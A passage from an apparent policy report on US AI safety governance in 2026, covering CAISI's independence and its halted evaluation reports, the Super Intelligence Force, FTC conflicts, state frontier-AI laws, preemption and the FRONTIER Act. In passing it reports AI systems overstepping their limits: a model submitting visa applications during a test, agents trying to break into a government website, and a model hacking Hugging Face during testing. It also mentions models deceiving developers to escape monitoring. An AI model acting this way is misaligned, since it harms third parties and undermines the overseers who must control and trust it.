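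CAISI officials were later asked to report informally to the White House as well, which gave them two sets of bosses. If Lutnick wanted a report on a new Chinese model in the same week that Cairncross wanted an American one tested for hacking, a small cyber team might have to choose between them, with no published rule on whose request took priority. Informal instructions are also harder for Congress to trace, because they may leave no written record.

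The administration had a coordination problem. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials in early White House discussions about Mythos. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, but not CAISI's director. Fall met Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday to discuss technical matters. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for demands friendlier to the industry.

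People who favor closer White House control can argue that good evidence fails to reach decision-makers this way. CAISI had tested the technology, but the people making the decision worked in another building and had their own sources of advice. If CAISI's senior staff worked for Kratsios and Cairncross, someone involved in the decision would know what the tests had found. The White House can also settle disputes between departments, which neither NIST nor Lutnick can do.

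Critics worry that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. Political pressure could also work against a company. An administration that removed a director partly over ties to Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on Anthropic's next model. The AP story, carried by ABC News, describes these as fears about the new arrangement and does not report that anyone has changed a finding.

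There is a strong case for coordination, but it only requires decision-makers to see CAISI's results quickly, not to choose its director or approve its reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics works roughly this way. The president's economic advisers see the monthly job figures the evening before everyone else, but the bureau publishes them on dates it has announced far in advance. When Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, the figures were already public.

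### The halt to publication

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 contains no ban on publishing, although the timing of the order, which Trump signed on June 2, makes it an obvious possible explanation for the withheld reports. Officials might cite the order's classified cyber tests as a reason to withhold hacking scores, but those tests would not explain withholding a report on biology or on how easily a chatbot follows malicious instructions.

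No one has publicly identified who gave the instruction. Transformer attributes the decision only to "the administration." Lutnick and NIST's leadership each had the authority to stop publication, and White House staff could have asked either of them to do it. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In the fall the White House did not specifically answer the Associated Press's questions about CAISI and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and the science advisers' report on risk.

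It matters who made the decision, because different officials might have had very different reasons. A NIST manager might have paused publication for a few weeks to check that reports did not reveal classified methods. A political appointee might have wanted to protect a company, or to avoid evidence that contradicted a decision. Congress could find out by asking for the written instruction, if there is one, or by having the Commerce Department's inspector general investigate.

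There are good arguments for keeping some results secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to everyone, including people who want to make a weapon. A foreign government could use detailed hacking scores to decide which American models are worth stealing. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model if they trust that its weaknesses will not appear in the news before it goes on sale.

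Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests and keeps a hospital from using the results to choose between two models. Congress cannot tell whether evaluators are doing careful work for its $10 million. Publishing selectively could be worse than publishing nothing. If CAISI released only its reports on Chinese models, readers would get a misleading picture of how American models compare, even if each report were accurate. This concern is current because NIST has listed CAISI work on a new Chinese model since the halt.

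Evaluators can often publish their findings without the dangerous details. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek included scores and methods, and UK AISI regularly publishes its results. Software security researchers have long handled a similar problem by telling a company about a flaw privately and publishing after a set period, often 90 days. Once OpenAI had fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, for example, there was little reason to hide them. This method works less well when nobody can fix the problem, as with a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In such cases, CAISI could publish a short summary and give the full report to members of Congress and staff with security clearances.

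### Who pays

Department officials could punish CAISI by giving it less than the $10 million maximum that Congress set. If the White House asked Congress for more one year, it could also ask for less the next.

The companies that CAISI tests also have some influence over its resources. If Anthropic withdrew its promised computing power after a critical report, evaluators would have to run fewer tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which is less worrying because Congress would decide the amount and OpenAI could not withdraw the money.

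The FDA has a safer way to take money from industry. Drug companies pay fees that cover a large share of its work on medicines, but they owe those fees by law, so a company cannot stop paying if the FDA rejects its drug.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on Truth Social on October 4, 2026. He wrote that it would coordinate federal efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," and promised to protect Americans' interests. He also said it would work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The American Bazaar. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day.

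Jay Clayton leads the AI task force with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. The other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, the former AI czar (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Neither Lutnick nor Raman is listed, so the office with the most experience testing models for the government may have to rely on others to present its findings.

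Gold reports that the group adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15. A charter can set out who attends, what they study and when they must finish, but it cannot give the group legal power over companies. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg.

Clayton and Cairncross will run a group on the Joint Commitment, and Michael will set up a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

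This warning carries no penalty of its own, but each leader can use his agency's powers or influence its decisions. A company that reports an accident late might face questions from the FTC or lose a Pentagon contract.

Michael is an awkward choice to receive the reports because he wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to justify its supply-chain label on Anthropic. The company must now decide how candidly to report its accidents to him. Aviation has a better system, where pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information with the regulator that could suspend their licenses.

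### The FTC chairman's two jobs

Ferguson helps lead the task force, where he works with OpenAI and Anthropic on their voluntary promises. The FTC is also investigating both companies, and he could end up voting to bring a case against them.

The overlap has some benefits. Ferguson can more easily tell when a company lies to customers about keeping its promises if he knows exactly what it agreed to. He can also warn other officials when a proposed arrangement would conflict with consumer law.

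The risks are larger. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, so Ferguson regularly does work for the White House involving the same companies that his agency is supposed to investigate on the evidence. A company might hope that a concession to the president would make the FTC more lenient. Another might tell the task force less about an accident because the FTC's chairman would hear it too. Federal law restricts whom the FTC can show the documents it obtains by subpoena, which gives companies some protection when information moves from the FTC to the task force, but Ferguson still knows what he heard at task force meetings when he returns to the FTC.

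He could reduce the problem by leaving the investigation to the other commissioners or by staying out of task force discussions about companies under investigation.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress designed the FTC to resist presidential pressure. Its commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five can belong to one party. Under the 1914 statute, a president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy differences.

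In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these faults. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered the government to let her return. On September 22, 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep her out of office while it considered whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by the Court's other two liberals.

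That ruling weakened the old protection in practice, even if some of it remained in law. A commissioner who displeases the president can lose the job immediately, then spend months or years trying to get it back. The firings also left the FTC with only Republican commissioners, so no commissioner from the other party could see the agency's confidential files or publish a dissent if it dropped a case for political reasons.

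Trump has also directed the FTC's work. In February 2025 he ordered officials at independent agencies not to adopt legal positions that contradict his own or the attorney general's. His December 2025 order on state AI laws gave the FTC 90 days to publish a statement about laws that affect the truthfulness of AI models. The agency issued a proposed version on July 1, 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), more than three months late.

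Supporters of presidential control see this as democracy working properly. Voters elect the president but cannot vote out a commissioner who ignores the president's policies. That argument is persuasive for choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. It is weaker for factual questions, such as whether a model can find flaws in banking software, because an election cannot change the answer.

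*Slaughter* makes fixed terms a risky way to secure an AI commission's independence. A single director would be riskier still, since the Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the lone head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal. An office that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection than one that could fine companies, because it would use less of the president's power to enforce the law.

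Whatever the rules on firing officials, Congress can also require an office to publish its results by a certain date or send them to congressional committees. A new director would have the same duty, and officials who wanted to suppress a report would have to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

### Where the evaluators could sit

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI. Obernolte's bill to write the office into law would require a study of moving it out of NIST and making it either another Commerce Department office or a separate agency within the department. Transformer's sources said lawmakers had also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

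| Home | Main advantage | Who could replace its leader | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A long record of public technical work, and existing agreements with developers | Commerce officials, or the White House through them | NIST normally publishes its research, but the 2026 halt shows that officials can stop it |
| Separate Commerce office | More direct access to the secretary | The secretary or the president | Little change unless Congress requires publication |
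| Energy Department | Weapons expertise, secure facilities and supercomputers | The Energy secretary or the president | More results might be classified |
| NSA | Hacking expertise and a large staff | The president | Very little would become public |
| New agency | Congress could design its independence from the start | The president, perhaps with limits | Congress could make publication a legal duty |

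The main argument for NIST is its reputation. It has little power to punish companies, so they have less reason to fear sharing a model with it, and scientists elsewhere are used to relying on its measurements. Its weakness is that it sits low in the Commerce Department, where political officials can easily overrule it.

A separate Commerce office would remove one layer of managers but leave Lutnick in charge. The draft Great American AI Act would also have the office license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Some lawmakers doubt that any Commerce office is suitable, because the department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a company that its product is dangerous.

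The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. The Energy Department is a partner of AI companies, with which it shares supercomputers, and the Pentagon buys their models. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so White House officials could not fire a researcher there as directly as they removed Burns, but the department could still change the contract or classify the results.

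The NSA already sets the threshold for covered frontier models, so it would need the least preparation to take over cyber testing. It would also be the hardest agency for outsiders to check. The congressional intelligence committees can see secret findings, but their members usually cannot tell the public what they have read. Trump fired the NSA's director in April 2025, which suggests that the agency's technical standing offers little protection from politics.

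Congress could write all four parts of independence into a new agency's founding law. The agency might resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes what it finds but leaves regulation to others. That model does not fully protect independence, since Trump removed one of the board's members in 2025. A new agency would also need years to hire staff and earn companies' trust, and merging CAISI into it could interrupt testing.

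Congress could instead create a small evaluation office of its own, as it did in 1972 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science until they cut its funding in 1995. The president could not fire the new office's director, and the office could publish freely and check CAISI's work. But the Constitution would prevent it from enforcing rules against companies, and developers might hesitate to give unreleased models to an office that works for hundreds of members of Congress.

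CAISI's independence depends more on the rules in the statute than on which department houses it. Moving it to the Energy Department without new rules would mostly change which secretary could stop a report. Keeping it at NIST with a legal duty to publish, a protected budget and a public record of outside instructions would affect its independence much more, and would let testing continue. Expertise is a better reason to divide the work among agencies. The NSA and the Energy laboratories could run tests that depend on secret knowledge, and CAISI could report as much of the results as it safely can.

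Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident could suddenly create interest in strengthening CAISI. Members of Congress would then be deciding quickly which agency should house the evaluators. The NSA and the Energy Department, which already have cleared staff and secure computers, would have an advantage over an agency that did not yet exist.

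## Congress and the states: who makes binding rules

Government evaluators, whichever agency they work in, will depend on AI companies' consent until a legislature requires companies to cooperate. At the federal level, Congress would have to impose that requirement, because executive orders cannot create a general duty to test frontier models or report accidents, and older statutes probably do not.

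State legislatures can also impose such duties. States have a general power to protect their residents, so California did not need federal permission to regulate AI developers that do business there. Passing a bill was also easier than in Congress, because Democrats controlled both houses of California's legislature and the governorship, whereas most bills in Congress need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, a majority in the House and the president's signature. Even so, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025.

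### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could, in a single incident, help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

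Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Some differences remain, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also requires large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill,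 SB 315, which adds independent audits.

Neither the California law nor the New York law requires a company to submit a model for government testing or lets the state block a release. Both also define incidents narrowly. A company generally has to report losing control of a model only if someone is hurt, although it must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The AI agents that tried to break into the Education Department's website in June 2026 injured nobody, so their developer probably would not have had to report the attempt under either law.

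### Preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When the two conflict, the state law loses its force, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if federal rules leave no room for state ones.

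If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days and did not mention state law, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive, because a company could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. If Congress also barred states from regulating incident reporting, New York's deadline would be void.

An executive order cannot override state AI laws by itself. It must use a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has not provided one for this purpose. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but they too need authority from Congress.

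### The December 2025 order

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had refused to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language in November. Three weeks later, on December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

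The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

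The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado without proving the old law invalid. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it in 2024, long before the task force existed.

The funding conditions make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from BEAD, a federal broadband program. These funds are the money left over after states have paid for building networks. Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's preemption efforts in late November and did not report that any state had lost money this way. A state that lost funds could argue in court that Congress created the program to expand internet access and never made the money depend on AI policy. Still, a governor who needs the money might veto an AI bill rather than spend two years in court.

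In its proposed statement, which the order also called for, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, which is only the agency's opinion. A judge could be persuaded by it but would not have to follow it.

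Trump asked his advisers for a bill to send to Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard," but Congress had not turned it into law by December.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, is the narrower of the two main proposals in Congress. It would write CAISI into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" and keep it inside NIST. It would not place duties on developers, create a system of licensed auditors or preempt state laws. Companies would still choose whether to sign testing agreements, and the center would have no power to make or enforce rules.

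The bill would nevertheless change CAISI's position in Washington. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. In June 2026 that would have put CAISI in the discussions about Mythos and Fable. The center would also have to publish its definition of the models that deserve special attention, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. It could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, well above the usual federal limit.

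One clause would bar any government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gives the center. This should make companies more candid. But if a company showed the center that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the Commerce Department might be unable to act on the warning. It is unclear whether the clause also covers the results of the center's own tests.

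Several other provisions are weaker than supporters of an independent CAISI might want. They allow but do not require the director to publish evaluations and the Commerce secretary to study moving the center out of NIST. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law.

Before approving the bill in June, the House Science Committee added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Science Committee's bill had not become law by December.

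### How the June funding amendments failed

Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered his funding amendment in committee and then withdrew it, but Transformer reports that the House's spending ceiling stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

The House Science Committee's official record supports Roll Call's account of the sequence of events. It lists Obernolte's funding amendment as offered and withdrawn, along with another that would have let CAISI hire as many technical experts as it needed. It also lists an amendment by Zoe Lofgren on CAISI's appropriations and the repayment of loans as offered and withdrawn.

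Transformer's sources may still be right about the reason, because the amendments had support. The committee's chairman, Babin, thought CAISI might need even more than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Most likely, the ceiling made the amendments impractical, so their sponsors raised the issue in public and then withdrew them. The sources might also have meant other drafts that never reached the committee meeting.

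### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after the news of Mythos's hacking abilities, and they released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft also covered AI education and layoffs, but its central part would have turned much of California's approach into federal law.

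Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to CAISI, and hire an "independent verification organization" to check every six months whether they were following the rules and whether their safeguards were good enough. CAISI would license these auditors and could order extra audits, for example after an accident. This would give CAISI some power over companies for the first time, though mostly through auditors whose advice the companies could decline.

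In return, states could not enforce laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years. They could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer or use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, and warned that development is hard to distinguish from use. A state could probably still require a chatbot to tell users that it is not a person, but might not be able to require the developer to retrain the model to stop encouraging self-harm.

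The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Most Democrats found the preemption clause too broad, and Transformer judged that this "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress. Nobody introduced it as a single bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked version of the draft's frontier-model rules, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its requirements depend on a developer's size. Every company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a report when it releases the model and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a public safety framework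 and an annual outside audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed verification organization.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
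| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Licensed auditor, every six months | Annual audit for large developers; licensed assessor reporting at least every six months for very large ones |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on state laws | None | None | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas, with no end date |
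| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Never introduced | In committee; sponsors revising it |

The licensed assessor would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not withhold bad findings. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and it would not have to accept every recommendation. An assessor who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours.

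The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Defying either order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would be the government's only lawful way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the limit would bind the president too. It would give developers a clearer process than Anthropic had when Commerce forced Fable offline. But a first order could easily last longer than the 18 days that Fable's controls did, and courts generally could not review it until a final order followed. Commerce might also keep using export controls by arguing that its concern was foreign spying rather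 than a catastrophe.

Under the bill, the Commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the assessors and receive the incident reports. The bill does not give these jobs to CAISI, so the government would need either to build another technical staff or to borrow CAISI's.

The FRONTIER Act would also cover more accidents than the state laws do. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and it applies to models that companies use only internally. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face during testing would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the bill would cover an agent that follows its instructions too aggressively, as the one on the Education Department's website may have done.

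Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no expiration date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. Attorneys general who opted in would receive the federal reports and could sue under the federal law. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already in force.

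LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after the House sent it to two committees on July 23. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption," under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so even the CAISI bill, which nobody on the committee opposed, will have to start again.

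The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Committees can also subpoena companies and officials without the president's agreement, and could use that power to ask who stopped CAISI from publishing its reports. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte will not, which helps explain why their bill is moving toward her position on state laws. A ban on state AI laws like the one in the 2025 budget bill now has little chance.

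The elections do not affect who runs the agencies. Lutnick still controls CAISI, the White House can still keep its testing framework secret, and Trump's executive orders and existing state laws remain in force. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Trump can veto any such standard. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Congress could make a veto politically harder by putting AI rules into a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill. This does not always prevent a veto. Trump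 vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### One national rule or several state rules?

The best argument for a single national rule is that companies usually train a model once and sell it across the country. A developer in Texas may have to follow California's law because it has customers there, although Texans had no vote on it. If every state defined "incident" in its own way, a company's lawyers could spend the first day after an accident working out whom to notify. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backs uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

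The federal government also has knowledge that states lack. New York's state government does not have nuclear weapons designers or the NSA's hackers, while a federal agency can compare an incident with classified intelligence.

For frontier models, however, the patchwork of state laws is still small. California's and New York's laws are similar enough that a company can write one framework for both and meet the shorter reporting deadline. They also apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford the paperwork. The burden is heavier for smaller companies that use AI in hiring or lending, where state rules differ more, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

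Supporters of state laws point to Congress's record on AI. *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects to leaving oversight to a federal government that has "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections." If courts struck down SB 53 tomorrow, large developers would have no general legal duty to publish a safety framework or report a catastrophic accident until New York's law took effect. States can also try different rules, such as Illinois's audits, and Congress can copy the ones that work.

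Preemption is therefore much easier to defend when the federal duties are at least as strong as the state duties they replace. The December order included no such duties, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly meet that standard. It would match New York's reporting deadline and add audits and an emergency power that no state law in force provides.

A federal floor would keep those gains and let states go further, but companies would lose some of the uniformity they want. The floor could also be hard to apply. For example, New York might shorten its deadline to 24 hours but require reports only when someone is hurt. Its rule would then be faster than the federal one but cover fewer accidents, and someone would have to decide whether it was "more protective."

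## Competing accounts of the federal role in AI safety

The fight over state laws reflects a more basic disagreement about what the federal government should do about AI safety. Five positions have prominent supporters, and some people accept more than one. The Trump administration has acted on three of them by relying on the companies' Joint Commitment, asking Congress for a larger CAISI, and giving the NSA the leading role in classified testing.

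### Leave safety to the industry

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump disagreed, blaming the warnings on "negative forces" and telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, thinks safety is up to the developers and that concern about AI "is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

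Together they make roughly this argument:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage over its rivals.
2. The United States is only months ahead of China.
3. Federal safety rules would slow American developers enough to lose that lead.
4. Developers can control the risks themselves, and lawsuits and customers punish those that fail to.
5. Therefore, the government should leave safety mainly to the developers.

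Sacks holds this view more firmly than his allies. Trump accepts that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, and Vance wants Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, told Fox News in May that models might need an FDA-like process before release.

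The third premise matters most, because a rule that caused no delay would not endanger the lead. In June Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how much a government check delays a release. The public got the model 13 days after the restricted preview began, a wait equal to 5% to 7% of the lead Sacks described. OpenAI's researchers could also work on their next model during the wait, so a similar check on every release would not add up to a lost lead. A slow licensing system would be far more dangerous to the lead. New drugs, for example, typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process.

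Critics also doubt that regulation would hurt only the American side. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, points out that China already has an extensive system of AI rules, assessments and technical standards. This weakens the claim that a regulated America would be racing an unregulated China, but it does not show that China's rules slow the training of its best models. According to another analysis, summarized in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), China's progress depends closely on America's, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. That is plausible if Chinese laboratories learn a lot by copying American models, but they would still catch up as American companies slowed down.

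Trump responds to concerns about AI's risks by saying that winning the race would help address them. He has also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). This is an argument for presidential discretion more than for self-policing. The June letter that took Fable offline was an example of that discretion, and gave Anthropic less warning than most regulations would have.

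The fourth premise is weaker than the third. Sacks told the chief executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." But if Anthropic slowed down alone, its customers could move to OpenAI, and if the two companies agreed to slow down together, they might violate antitrust law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposes an antitrust waiver, which he says would let them "form a cartel."

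He prefers product liability, which lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker. The European Union is also using liability, and from December 9, 2026, its rules let people claim for harm from defective software without proving the maker was careless. The threat of such lawsuits should make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it would do less to prevent a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage.

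### Build expertise first

IFP and Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, start from how little the government knows. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, likewise argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity. Their case runs as follows:

1. Good AI policy depends on knowing what models can do and what they will soon be able to do.
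2. Companies have most of this knowledge and keep much of it secret from their competitors.
3. The market will not supply officials with the answers they need.
4. Officials who act without those answers may miss a serious danger or restrict a useful technology for no benefit.
5. Therefore, the government should build its own expertise before it commits to major rules.

IFP says officials do not know, for example, how capable an open-weight model has to be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk, or whether attackers could exploit flaws in AI systems that the government already uses on its classified networks. It complains that company briefings are infrequent and "sanitized," and that nobody in government has the resources to answer many of the important questions.

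These groups do not all agree on what policies should follow. IFP wants lawmakers to avoid both overreacting and being caught by surprise. Mahmood hopes experts will also find regulations to remove. He argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have predicted AI's electricity needs years ago, letting the government loosen energy rules before a shortage. An expert office appeals both to people who want more regulation and to people who want less, which helps explain its wide support.

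The argument depends on having time to learn before making rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that there is time, and thinks even the government's current steps are at least a year behind the technology. The history of CAISI supports him, since CAISI had been responsible for tracking dangerous capabilities for about nine months when Mythos surprised the White House.

Waiting also poses a practical problem, because if companies have most of the knowledge, evaluators who depend on their consent will learn only what the companies choose to share. Supporters of building expertise first can point to the more than 40 evaluations CAISI has done without a law requiring cooperation. Those tests show what a finished model can do, but not necessarily what happened during its training or how the company uses it internally.

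A modest reporting law could solve much of this problem without requiring Congress to decide which models are too dangerous. Officials would learn from the reports and could write stricter rules later if needed. The CNAS report by Egan and her coauthors (2025) allows for this sequence, because it says the government needs to be able to respond to incidents and change policy quickly, as well as be aware of the technology.

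### Require tests and outside audits

Representative Lori Trahan and other supporters of a federal safety law want developers to have binding duties. Amodei makes a detailed case for such duties in his June 2026 essay, although Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal differ in their details. The shared argument is:

1. The most capable models can now help cause deaths or damage on a large scale.
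2. Competition pushes companies to release them too early.
3. Voluntary promises are unreliable when keeping them costs a company money.
4. Outside evaluators can recognize many of the dangers that a company has missed or played down.
5. Therefore, the law should require tests, outside audits and incident reports, and let the government stop a model that is too dangerous.

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought the risks were too unclear to regulate well, because a law might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices, such as California's SB 53. Amodei says Mythos showed that disclosure was no longer enough, and he now compares frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers.

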